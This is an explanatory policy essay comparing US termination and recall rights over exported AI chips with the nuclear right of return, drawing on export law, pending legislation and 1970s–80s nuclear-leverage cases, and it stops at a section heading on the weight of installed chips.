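# Termination and recall rights over exported AI chips, compared with nuclear fuel

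## What rights does a supplier keep over nuclear fuel and AI chips after export?

Termination and recall rights allow a supplier country to end further deliveries of goods it sells abroad and to demand back what it has already delivered. The United States has claimed both rights for decades in its civil nuclear trade, where a country that misuses American reactors or fuel risks losing them. It now also sells AI chips abroad on conditions, but it is less settled what it could do if a buyer broke them, because its chip controls grew out of ordinary export licensing rather than nuclear agreements.

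An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, which consists largely of multiplications and additions done many at a time. Examples include Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell. Training a large model takes many accelerators, so operators install them by the thousand in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast network links between the machines. Most nuclear power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, in which uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, makes up a few per cent of the uranium, compared with 0.7 per cent in nature. A reactor uses up its fuel and makes plutonium in the process, whereas an accelerator consumes only electricity and keeps working until it fails or its owner replaces it.

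After export, the partner (the country or company that received the goods) can break a condition of a chip sale in several ways. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened its hearing of December 3, 2026 by listing smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and "remote access workarounds" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote access can breach a condition without any chip going missing. Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips over a network while the chips stayed in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. At the same hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with his company's chips. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) leads with this admission.

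### Four responses to a breach

A supplier that discovers a breach can respond in four ways, alone or in combination. These responses differ considerably in who must act for them to work.

- A cutoff ends future supply and leaves in place everything the supplier has delivered. The supplier can do this alone, by refusing new export licences and cancelling old ones.
- Withdrawal of service ends repairs, spare parts, software updates and technical help for goods the partner already has. This too is up to the supplier and its companies, although the partner may find another mechanic.
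- Remote disablement makes an installed chip stop or slow down without anyone removing it. It depends on a mechanism in the chip or its software, such as the various chip-locking proposals describe, and on the partner failing to get round it. A fuel rod has no equivalent.
- A recall requires the partner to send the goods back physically. Somebody in the partner's country has to disconnect the equipment, pack it and let it leave, so short of force a partner can defeat a recall by refusing.

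American nuclear law has an explicit recall clause, while American chip law has strong provisions for cutoff, some for withdrawal of service, and none for recall.

### The right of return in nuclear agreements

*Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Nephew 2020) traces US policy from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which banned all transfers of nuclear material, equipment and technology, so there were no exports to recall. Once the Soviet Union and Britain had their own nuclear weapons, the ban looked futile, and in 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civil nuclear technology under controls. The revised Act of 1954 allowed exports to countries that had signed a cooperation agreement meeting the terms of its Section 123, known as a "123 agreement". The partner had to guarantee security safeguards and promise not to use the material for weapons or any other military purpose,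 or pass it on except as the agreement allowed, but the terms did not include a right for the United States to get anything back.

Partly because India set off a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978, which lengthened the list of required terms to nine. The fourth, Section 123(a)(4), is the right of return.

According to Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide written for Congress by its research service, the United States may demand the return of nuclear materials and equipment transferred under the agreement, as well as any "special nuclear material" produced through their use. This legal term includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Most reactor fuel is uranium-238, which does not split easily. When an atom of it absorbs a neutron, it becomes plutonium-239 over a few days, which can be used in a bomb once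 a chemical plant has separated it from the spent fuel. The American claim therefore covers plutonium that did not exist at the time of export. The wording also implies that the claim would cover plutonium produced in a reactor supplied by the United States, even if the uranium came from another supplier.

Under the ninth term, if the United States transfers sensitive nuclear technology, all the other terms, including return, also apply to material and facilities that the partner produces or builds with it. Such a transfer could happen under the newest 123 agreement, with Saudi Arabia, which went to Congress on August 24, 2026 for a 90-day review. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the agreement, found in its text a pathway to Saudi uranium enrichment, possibly with American technology.

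Only two events trigger the statutory right. One is the detonation of a nuclear explosive device by the partner. The other is the partner's terminating or abrogating its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body whose inspectors check that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. These are drastic acts. A partner that hid some material from inspectors, or shipped fuel to a third country without asking, would be in breach of the agreement and still would not have set off the statutory right of return. (The Act sets a minimum, and negotiators can agree on wider grounds in a particular agreement.)

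Kerr and Nikitin note that the 1978 Act also provided for halting exports if a country tested a nuclear device, violated its safeguards agreements, or continued work related to nuclear weapons. These grounds are broader than those for recall, which Congress reserved for a partner that had more or less abandoned its non-proliferation promises. A country can lose supply for violating safeguards even if it has not left the safeguards system altogether. The President can waive the halt on national security grounds.

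The right of return is one of the nine terms for agreements with countries that do not have recognised nuclear-weapon status, and the President may exempt an agreement from any of these terms. The United States has concluded more than twenty agreements with individual countries, and Kerr and Nikitin classify every one now in force as nonexempt. The right of return is therefore a standard part of American nuclear trade, but there is no known case of the United States exercising it.

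The Act also does not explain how a return would work. Section 123(a)(4) sets no deadline, price or procedure for collecting a reactor core from an unwilling government. The United States can demand a return, and the partner must then comply, but the clause cannot by itself bring the material back. Still, because the partner's government agreed to the clause in advance, a refusal would be a new and public breach of an international agreement, and other suppliers and the partner's own allies would have to take a position on it.

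Ordinarily, the supplier relies more on continuing controls than on the right of return. Under the same nine terms, safeguards on the transferred material and equipment are permanent. The partner also needs American consent before sending material to another country, enriching or reprocessing it, or storing transferred plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The chip rules have something comparable to these controls.

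### What an export licence does after delivery

No equivalent of a 123 agreement governs the sale of AI chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls their export through the Export Administration Regulations, which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau grants a licence to an exporter, such as Nvidia or a company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The importing country's government usually signs nothing, so if Washington later wants something from that government, it can usually cite only its own regulations.

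The regulations still apply to a chip after export, however. The 2018 Act covers exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within the same foreign country). A data-centre company in Malaysia that bought accelerators lawfully would still need American permission to sell them to a firm in China, even though neither company is American and the chips might never return to the United States. This is close to the nuclear rule against retransfer without consent.

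A licence can carry further conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, lists what an exporter must show before the bureau will consider, case by case, a sale to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer for their chips. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. The exporter must also name remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other listed places, or whose ultimate parent company is in one of them.

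Most of those conditions apply only until the chips arrive. After that, the buyer must still screen its customers, keep the chips physically secure, and stop unauthorised parties from renting time on them. The bureau also kept its presumption of denial for re-exports of these chips to China and transfers within China, which means it will normally refuse them. On paper, then, a Chinese buyer may not hand the chips to another Chinese company or let a barred company use them remotely.

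This is hard to enforce inside China. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, reports that Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, think the certifications face "significant verification challenges", since a buyer can redirect chips once they are in the country. Chips have no equivalent of the international inspectors who count nuclear material, and a supplier's rights against a breach are of little use if it never learns of the breach.

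If the bureau does learn of one, it has three main legal tools.

The US government can revise, suspend or revoke any export licence for AI chips without notice under the Export Administration Regulations. Revocation stops shipments that have not yet left, but it does not make earlier lawful deliveries unlawful or oblige the buyer to return the chips.

The United States can restrict the servicing of exported chips through General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to sell, transfer, finance, use or service a regulated item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. An engineer who knows that a rack of AI chips was smuggled, for example, may not repair it. The wording is broad enough to cover chips that left the United States lawfully but were later transferred unlawfully. It does not apply to a compliant partner's chips, so the United States would need new restrictions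 to withdraw service more widely, such as in a political dispute with no proven violation.

The US government can also seek penalties. A criminal conviction under the 2018 Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a diverted shipment worth $100 million could cost the offender $200 million. Companies with American offices, bank accounts or staff fear these penalties. A trading firm in a country that will not cooperate may have none of these ties, and then the strongest sanction left is an order cutting it off from American goods.

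### Is there any right to demand chips back?

No known public US statute or regulation gives the government a general right to demand the return of AI chips exported with its permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's listed conditions for H200-class sales to China do not include a duty to return chips if the buyer misbehaves. No known published chip deal between governments contains such a right either.

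Two provisions of US law come close to a right of recall. A court can order a person to forfeit the goods involved in an export offence, but only after a conviction, and in practice only if the goods are where American or cooperative foreign officials can seize them. The regulations also contain an exception for temporary exports, such as tools or exhibition pieces, which the exporter must normally bring home within a year. That duty falls on an exporter who still controls the goods, but it shows that American export law can require goods to be returned. The bureau could presumably write such a requirement into a licence for accelerators.

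A return clause may already exist. Export licences are confidential by law and companies seldom publish their sales contracts, so outsiders can't be sure what particular partners have agreed to. Even if one exists, a secret recall right could deter only the partner that signed it.

A second gap, which gets less attention than the missing recall clause, concerns what the exports are used to produce. The nuclear right of return covers plutonium produced from the fuel as well as the fuel itself. The comparable product of an AI chip is a trained model, but the January 2026 rule only sets conditions on who may use the chips and gives the supplier no claim to what they make. It is hard to see how such a claim would work, because a model's owner can return one copy of the file and keep another, whereas plutonium can be weighed by inspectors and shipped away. A partner that had already trained the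 model it wanted could return every chip and still keep much of the benefit of the breach.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act is the proposal in Congress that looks most like nuclear or arms-export law. It would give Congress a say before certain chips go to China and a few other countries of concern, but it would not give anyone the right to bring chips back. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill on December 18, 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology*, 2025). His committee approved it the following month by 42 votes to 2.

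Under the version that Mast offered for the annual defence bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days if the papers arrive between July 10 and September 7. It would also have to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" exist to keep the buyer from helping a hostile military or intelligence service. Congress could then stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution. The department would have to refuse licences for the most powerful chips. Existing licences for sales to the listed countries would end on the day the Act became law, and the department could issue new ones only after the administration had sent Congress a national AI strategy.

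All of these steps come before delivery. The most forceful is ending the existing licences, which amounts to a statutory cutoff. It would block the export of undelivered chips but would not recall those already delivered.

The review may do little to restrain a President. Khawam explains that the drafters copied it from the Arms Export Control Act, which has given Congress a similar window to review major weapons sales since 1976. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval since then, but none has blocked a sale, mainly because a President can veto them. Khawam still considers the review useful because notification makes a controversial sale public and forces the administration to use political capital on it. The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), was weaker on this point when Senator Jim Banks and five colleagues introduced it in April. Its paragraph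 on the waiting period includes the 30 days but does not provide for the joint resolution.

One part of the House text bears indirectly on recall. It would exempt a "trusted United States person", in practice a large American cloud company that meets security standards, from some licensing requirements when it installs chips in countries outside the restricted group, provided the chips remain under its ownership and control. If an American company still owns the chips in a foreign data centre, the partner is a customer buying computing time, and the supplier can close the account without asking for anything back. The host government could still seize the data centre. But for a supplier worried about breaches, keeping title looks more useful than a contractual right to demand the return of chips that someone else owns.

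The AI OVERWATCH Act was close to passage in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Banks had secured its inclusion in the Senate's defence bill by July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On December 3 Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach three bills to the defence package and needed only Scott's approval, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Faisal reports that AI OVERWATCH would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, keep a 30-day congressional window for other advanced chips, and deal with remote access to chips in overseas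 data centres. Another of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips, which would help detect the breaches that must be found before any of the four responses can be used.

### Three tests of a threat

A supplier wants these powers mainly to deter breaches. If a partner expects a breach to bring a painful response, it may keep to the conditions, and the chips can stay where they are. Whether the partner expects this depends on whether the threat passes three tests.

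A supplier needs both legal authority and practical means to carry out its threat, and it may well have only one of them. Under the nuclear right of return, the United States has clear authority, granted by the partner, but no sure means of removing fuel from a country that will not release it. For a recall of chips, it appears to lack both the authority and a sure means. Cutting off future shipments is much easier, since the government already decides which shipments may leave.

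A supplier that is able to carry out a threat may still choose not to, because doing so usually hurts the supplier too. Its companies lose sales, an ally may take offence, and the partner may turn to a rival permanently. The supplier has every reason to sound resolute before a breach, but afterwards it would have to accept this harm when the damage it hoped to prevent has already happened. Partners know this, so they will give more weight to the supplier's past actions, including Washington's licensing decisions of 2025 and 2026, than to the text of a clause. A threat is credible if the partner believes the supplier is both able and willing to carry it out.

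Even a credible threat may fail to deter a breach if the partner would lose less than it gains, or would lose it too late to matter. Suppose a partner wants to lend its accelerators to a forbidden military project for six months. If the supplier responds by selling it no more chips, and the partner has just filled its data centres, it may not feel the loss for a year or two. By then the project will be over, and the officials who approved it may have left their posts. The same cutoff would do much more harm to a partner halfway through a large expansion. The threat also weakens if the partner doubts it will be caught. A partner that puts the chance of discovery at one in four will count only a quarter of the threatened loss against what it stands to gain.

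## How much leverage did dependence on nuclear fuel give the supplier?

A reactor can run for months or years after its supplier stops sending fuel, using the fuel already in its core. A supplier's leverage from threatening a cutoff therefore depends largely on whether the partner can find other fuel in time. In 1970 a partner outside the Soviet bloc could buy enriched uranium from practically no one but the United States, but by 1980 it had several other sellers. The United States pressed South Korea, Taiwan, Europe and India over their nuclear programmes during this change, so these disputes are a fair test of how much leverage the dependence gave it.

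### From cutoff to shutdown

Nearly all the power reactors that American companies have sold abroad are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so these reactors need low-enriched rather than natural uranium. A fuel factory presses the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets, stacks the pellets in long metal tubes, and bundles a few hundred tubes into an assembly. The core of a large pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind, holds 150 to 200 assemblies.

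As the reactor runs, its uranium-235 is used up, and the fragments of split atoms build up and absorb neutrons. Every 12 to 24 months, most often 18, the operator shuts the reactor down for a few weeks to replace the most heavily used third or so of the fuel assemblies and rearrange the rest.

A reactor produces about three gigawatts of heat to generate one gigawatt of electricity. Running 90 per cent of the time, it releases 3 × 365 × 0.9, or roughly 985, gigawatt-days of heat in a year. Modern fuel gives about 50 gigawatt-days per tonne of uranium before the operator removes it, so the reactor uses about 20 tonnes a year. If it refuels every 18 months, it needs 30 tonnes each time, a third of a core of about 90 tonnes. Fuel in the 1970s gave only about 30 gigawatt-days per tonne, so a reactor of the same size needed about 33 tonnes a year and usually refuelled annually.

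The time between cutoff and shutdown depends on the date of the last refuelling and on how much finished fuel the operator has in store. For a reactor on an 18-month cycle, the months of full power left after a cutoff are:

| Finished fuel in store | Cutoff just before refuelling | Average | Cutoff just after refuelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| One reload | 18 | 27 | 36 |
| Two reloads | 36 | 45 | 54 |

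A reasonable guess is that utilities typically stock one reload of finished fuel, which would let a reactor run for an average of a little over two years after supplies stopped. With the annual refuelling of the 1970s, the average would have been 18 months. European utilities have recently held enough uranium for two to three years of use, but much of it is useful only if someone is willing to enrich it or make it into fuel assemblies.

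The operator can stretch these times. When the core can no longer sustain full power, the reactor can usually run for another two or three months at falling output. Running at half power from the start makes the fuel last roughly twice as long, but the missing electricity has to be bought elsewhere. A fuel cutoff therefore takes effect slowly, which gives the government time to look for another supplier.

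How hard it is for a buyer to find another supplier depends on what the buyer needs. Enriched uranium is a commodity, and a reactor can use it regardless of who enriched it. Fuel assemblies are harder to replace because manufacturers build them for a particular type of reactor, and the safety regulator must approve any substitute. In the 1970s, enrichment was the scarce item.

### How the American monopoly ended

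The US Atomic Energy Commission and its successor agencies were the only suppliers of enriched uranium outside the communist countries until European plants began commercial operation in the late 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*. By 2014 the United States had 7 per cent of world enrichment capacity, and the only plant operating there belonged to Urenco, a European consortium. The American companies General Electric and Westinghouse also directly supplied about three dozen reactors to foreign utilities between the 1960s and the 1980s.

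The monopoly began to weaken before the European plants were ready. The Soviet Union started enriching uranium for Western European customers in the early 1970s. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, which led to Urenco. France set up Eurodif, whose plant at Tricastin opened in 1979 and eventually reached about 10.8 million separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year. A one-gigawatt reactor needs about 120,000 units a year, so Eurodif alone could supply about 90 such reactors.

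Washington helped its competitors in 1974, when the Atomic Energy Commission ran short of capacity, stopped accepting new long-term contracts, and then reclassified as conditional almost half of the requests it had already received. A foreign utility planning a reactor for 1982 could no longer be sure of American fuel, even if its government did everything Washington asked. The utility had good commercial reasons to sign with another supplier, apart from any worry about political pressure.

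### South Korea, 1974 to 1976

President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) follows the American response through declassified cables. Park's government wanted to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which would separate plutonium from spent fuel, and maintained that the plant was for study and research. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll told the South Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. The ambassador conceded that this point was "devastating".

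Washington demanded that Seoul cancel its purchase of a reprocessing plant. In mid-1975, Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff described the proposed threat to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*. The embassy would point out that the plant could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, particularly a pending Export-Import Bank loan for Kori-2, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. It would also offer support for a shared reprocessing plant in East Asia. Lodal and Elliott thought even officials who favoured weapons could probably accept a delay if the alternative was losing the power reactors.

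Seoul refused in September and again in October. On November 18, two senior State Department officials advised Kissinger to take a harder line (Habib and Lord 1975, *Korean Reprocessing*). They proposed warning Seoul that the United States would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, and that future cooperation between the two governments could suffer. The plan explicitly ruled out breaching existing contracts, including the fuel supply for Kori-1 and Kori-2. It also ruled out completely ending private American nuclear trade or threatening the alliance.

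The plan did not interfere with fuel already under contract, though people often cite this case as a success for nuclear leverage. A fuel cutoff could not have reduced South Korea's electricity supply in 1975, because its first power reactor, Kori-1, did not enter commercial service until 1978. South Korea was vulnerable because it was about to build a fleet of reactors and needed foreign money, equipment and fuel for all of them.

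The loan threat was also easy to believe, because the relevant committees in Congress had already warned that they were unlikely to approve the credits unless Seoul gave up the plant. The administration could tell Park that the loan would fail without any action on its part, so it didn't have to persuade him that it was willing to punish an ally.

Even so, Habib and Lord suspected that Park thought they were bluffing or that he could buy elsewhere. French companies were discussing reactor sales with Korean officials, and those sales might have displaced American ones. Habib and Lord acknowledged that the availability of other suppliers reduced American leverage. Withholding credits could even reduce it further by giving the French a commercial advantage.

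South Korea cancelled the contract in January 1976 once it realised that France would not deliver, according to *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024). President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had been holding back his approval, and in December 1975 the French company told a Korean official that Giscard doubted the plant was for purely peaceful use. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, had also made its cooperation depend on cancellation. France, a rival supplier to the United States, wanted a powerful American computer and technical help with its missiles, so Washington could offer France incentives as well as withhold help from South Korea.

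In mid-January 1976, the American ambassador reported a conversation with South Korea's deputy prime minister (*US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, 1976). The minister said his government had come a long way towards reversing its position, but asked Washington not to push too fast. Seoul still wanted assurances of what the United States would do in return. Park suspended the wider weapons programme only that December, under what the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes as immense American pressure.

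### Taiwan, 1976 to 1988

Taiwan had even fewer alternatives. Most governments had switched recognition to Beijing, and the American companies General Electric and Westinghouse were supplying its power reactors. Its most worrying facility was a Canadian research reactor that ran on natural uranium, the same model as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Washington did not control the fuel for that reactor, but it used its leverage over the power programme to change what Taiwan did with the research reactor.

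*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) describes three confrontations in three years. In September 1976 the United States insisted that no reprocessing take place on the island, and Taiwan promised to stop all related activities. Inspectors then found an exit from the research reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover, along with other signs of possible diversion. In March 1977 the American ambassador gave Premier Chiang Ching-kuo much larger demands. Taiwan was to place all its present and future nuclear facilities under its agreement with the United States, give up work leading to weapons-usable material, suspend the research reactor, and transfer all its plutonium to the United States.

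Chiang accepted the next month. Taiwan ended a deal for reprocessing technology, closed a laboratory that could have separated small amounts of plutonium, and stopped the reactor under the pretext of routine maintenance. As in South Korea, the timing helped the supplier, because in May a senior Taiwanese official was in Washington to discuss licensing the island's first nuclear power reactor.

In 1978, after these promises, an American team found signs of secret work on uranium enrichment. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang, by then president, raising doubts about whether nuclear exports could continue, and specifically about a pending export licence for more power reactors. Chiang complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but within a week he gave a broader assurance than before.

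The demand for Taiwan's plutonium is perhaps the closest the United States came to a nuclear recall. Some of the plutonium had come from the United States, which supplied a small separated amount for experiments, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. But Washington asked for it in a diplomatic note, a year before the right of return became law. Canada had supplied the research reactor's original fuel and at first agreed to take back the spent fuel. By September 1978 the plan was to store and process the spent fuel in the United States instead. Shipments to a government site in South Carolina continued during the 1980s and early 1990s, and the removal depended on Taiwan's cooperation throughout.

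In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and an American informant, disappeared with his family. American officials soon visited the institute and found a new facility for handling radioactive fuel. Taiwan had broken its earlier promises by building it, although it had not yet separated any plutonium there. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle the facility and shut the research reactor for good. This time a fuel cutoff would have been very serious, because Taiwan had six power reactors, which had supplied about half of its electricity in the mid-1980s.

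Taiwan gave way every time the United States pressed it, but eleven years after its sweeping concessions of 1977 it was again building something it had promised not to build. Because it was dependent, it yielded to pressure, but it did not reliably keep its promises, so the United States had to keep inspecting and recruiting informants to know when to apply pressure.

### Europe and India call the bluff

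In January 1977, Canada stopped uranium shipments to the European Community, Japan and Switzerland because they had not accepted stricter conditions, including a Canadian say over reprocessing. Shipments resumed after about a year. The Europeans accepted tighter terms, but on reprocessing, which they cared about most, they obtained an interim arrangement based on consultation. Their utilities had uranium stocks and could buy more elsewhere, so the Europeans did not have to negotiate quickly.

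The American attempt was less successful. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of March 1978 gave Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, 30 days to agree to renegotiate its cooperation agreement. Euratom, whose most resistant member was France, let the deadline pass, and in April the United States suspended exports of enriched uranium. The suspension ended in July, after Euratom agreed to talks. The talks moved so slowly that American presidents issued annual waivers to continue supply until a new agreement took effect in 1996. Europe had given up very little, and its governments had another reason to buy from Urenco and Eurodif.

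India's two reactors at Tarapur came closest to a pure test of fuel leverage. General Electric had built them, and the United States had promised in a 1963 agreement to supply all their enriched uranium for 30 years. After the 1978 Act, the United States threatened to stop supplying the fuel unless India opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. India refused, and argued that if the United States broke its promise, India would be free of its own obligations, including the limits on reprocessing the spent fuel. American officials worried that a cutoff might cost them the controls they already had. President Carter approved a further shipment in 1980 over the objections of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over as supplier. China and Russia later supplied fuel as well, and the reactors kept running without India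 ever accepting the original demand.

### How much of the leverage came from fuel?

South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defence as well as their reactors. India did not depend on it for defence. The Europeans did, but they had no reason to think that Washington would abandon them over reprocessing. Whether a country had reason to fear losing American protection matches the results about as well as fuel dependence does.

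Some American officials knew that they could not separate the dispute over reprocessing from the defence relationship. Lodal and Elliott criticised the State Department for assuming that it could. In a companion memo, they noted that Park had publicly tied any use of the nuclear option to whether American security guarantees continued. Under the November plan, diplomats were to stress that cancellation was of "key importance" for the whole relationship. The plan contained no threat to the alliance, but South Korean officials would probably have inferred one.

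The guarantees also worked as a reward. According to research reviewed by Choi and Lee, Seoul gave up the programme after President Ford strengthened the American commitment and assured Park that troops and tactical nuclear weapons would stay. Some of these scholars think Park had been willing to stop for some time and was holding out for more in return. If so, the threat to the loan explains less of the outcome than it seems to. Etel Solingen, whose work Choi and Lee also discuss, puts more weight on trade, because South Korea and Taiwan depended on exports to markets led by the United States and a bomb would have endangered those exports.

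The National Security Archive, which published many of the Taiwan documents, attributes Taiwan's responsiveness to its position as a relatively dependent ally. That dependence could include arms, trade and diplomatic protection as well as fuel. The United States kept selling Taiwan weapons after ending their defence treaty at the close of 1979, so the treaty's end does little to separate the influence of fuel from that of military support. When Taiwan gave way in 1988, it still needed both American fuel and American arms, and nobody can say with confidence which mattered more.

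Pakistan is a comparable case without the security guarantee. Canada stopped supplying fuel for the Karachi reactor in December 1976, when Pakistan would not accept wider safeguards. The reactor used natural uranium, so Pakistan did not need enrichment services. Within a few years it was making its own fuel, and its weapons programme continued. This was only one small reactor that was easy to fuel, but it fits the pattern at Tarapur, where the supplier also had little to withhold except fuel.

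### Reactors of Russian design

Russia today has more leverage over some of its customers than the United States had over Europe in 1978. The VVER, the standard Russian power reactor, is also a light-water reactor, but its fuel assemblies are hexagonal, while Western ones are square. A utility with a VVER could buy enriched uranium from Urenco and still have no assemblies that fit the core. Helmeci and Goldman (2025) argue in *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance* that for this reason the real leverage in nuclear exports comes from fuel rather than from building reactors.

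Replacing Russian fuel took decades. Westinghouse began work on fuel for VVER reactors in the 1990s. A consortium that included Westinghouse supplied a Finnish plant between 2001 and 2007, but the plant then went back to Russian fuel. The Czech plant at Temelín also tried Westinghouse fuel and returned to the Russian supplier after some of the Westinghouse assemblies bent in use. Ukraine loaded a few trial assemblies from Westinghouse into one reactor in 2005 and took a larger delivery in 2009. Some of the assemblies were damaged in 2012, and Westinghouse had to strengthen the design.

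Helmeci and Goldman date Ukraine's full break with Russian fuel to 2020. That looks too early for the whole fleet, since the two smaller VVERs at Rivne received their first Westinghouse assemblies only in 2023. Either way, the switch took about 15 years or more from the first trial, while a reactor with one reload in store would have run out of fuel in about two years.

No other European country had moved far from Russian fuel before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Bulgaria, Finland and the Czech Republic signed contracts with Westinghouse that year, and Slovakia followed in 2023. They could do so quickly because the development work was largely finished. Hungary signed in 2024 with the French company Framatome, which could not yet make VVER fuel independently and might have to use a Russian licence and a joint factory with Russia's state fuel company. Helmeci and Goldman see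 a risk that Hungary would remain dependent on Russia under this arrangement.

Russia is not known to have cut off any of these European customers, but their dependence discouraged them from acting against it. The European Union banned Russian coal and most Russian oil in 2022 but left nuclear fuel out of its sanctions for years afterwards, partly because several members had no other way to run their reactors. Helmeci and Goldman estimate that Russia would lose only about $433 million a year if Europe's VVER operators outside Ukraine switched entirely to other suppliers. A supplier can evidently gain a good deal of protection from even a modest trade if the customer cannot replace the product.

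### Partners that decide to make their own

Each threat also gave partners a reason to escape their dependence. In 1975, Brazil agreed to buy reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Habib and Lord acknowledged that strict American export rules were a significant reason the United States lost that market. Iran bought a share in Eurodif in the 1970s, but France kept the technology, and after the 1979 revolution Iran received no enriched uranium from its investment. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason Iran must enrich its own uranium.

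South Korea, which gave up its reprocessing plant in 1976, is again asking for control over its fuel. It now has 26 reactors and exports its own designs, but it still imports enriched uranium. *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta 2026) lists ending that dependence among South Korea's reasons for wanting enrichment, along with a shortage of storage for spent fuel and a wish to compete better for export contracts. American negotiators had described the earlier position on this as "not now" rather than "no, never". A joint statement by the two governments in November 2025 appeared to allow enrichment, although officials in Washington have been less enthusiastic than those in Seoul.

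Suppliers that want to prevent the spread of enrichment therefore have a reason to give up some of their leverage. The Congressional Research Service points out that a well-functioning fuel market should reduce the need for countries to build their own plants. The IAEA keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about one full core for a large reactor, for members that lose their supply for reasons that are neither commercial nor technical. A country in good standing with its inspectors has less to fear from a political cutoff, and so less reason to build an enrichment plant that could also make material for bombs.

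### When did the threat work?

The two clear successes, South Korea in 1976 and Taiwan in 1977, came before either partner had a power reactor in commercial service. Both were planning many reactors and would need American equipment, licences and goodwill for years to come. Washington's demands also did little harm to their civilian programmes, since neither country needed reprocessing to produce electricity. In the South Korean case, the United States had also persuaded France, the alternative supplier, to hold back. Otherwise Park might well have kept his French reprocessing plant and bought French reactors too.

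A cutoff achieved much less where other suppliers were willing to sell. France could replace American fuel at Tarapur because the assembly design was no great obstacle and the United States preferred a French supply to a complete break. The European utilities had enough fuel to outlast a three-month suspension easily. A VVER operator in 2005, with perhaps two years of fuel and no proven substitute, would have been in a far weaker position than Tarapur or the European utilities. How long the buyer's stock lasts relative to how long a replacement takes explains these cases better than the supplier's share of the world market.

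Threatening to cut off fuel also worked better than cutting it off. South Korea and Taiwan both gave way without the United States having to stop their fuel. Partners that lost their supply, or nearly lost it, found another seller, made their own fuel, or waited for the supplier to relent. Canada's 1977 embargo is a partial exception because it won tighter terms from customers who wanted to keep buying Canadian uranium.

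## Could installed AI chips be physically taken back?

The United States recovered Taiwan's plutonium because Taiwan agreed to give it up. Recalling AI chips would also require the partner's agreement, but removing them would then be fairly easy. About ten cargo flights could carry away all the chips the United States licensed for one of its large Gulf buyers in November 2025.

### What 35,000 chips weigh

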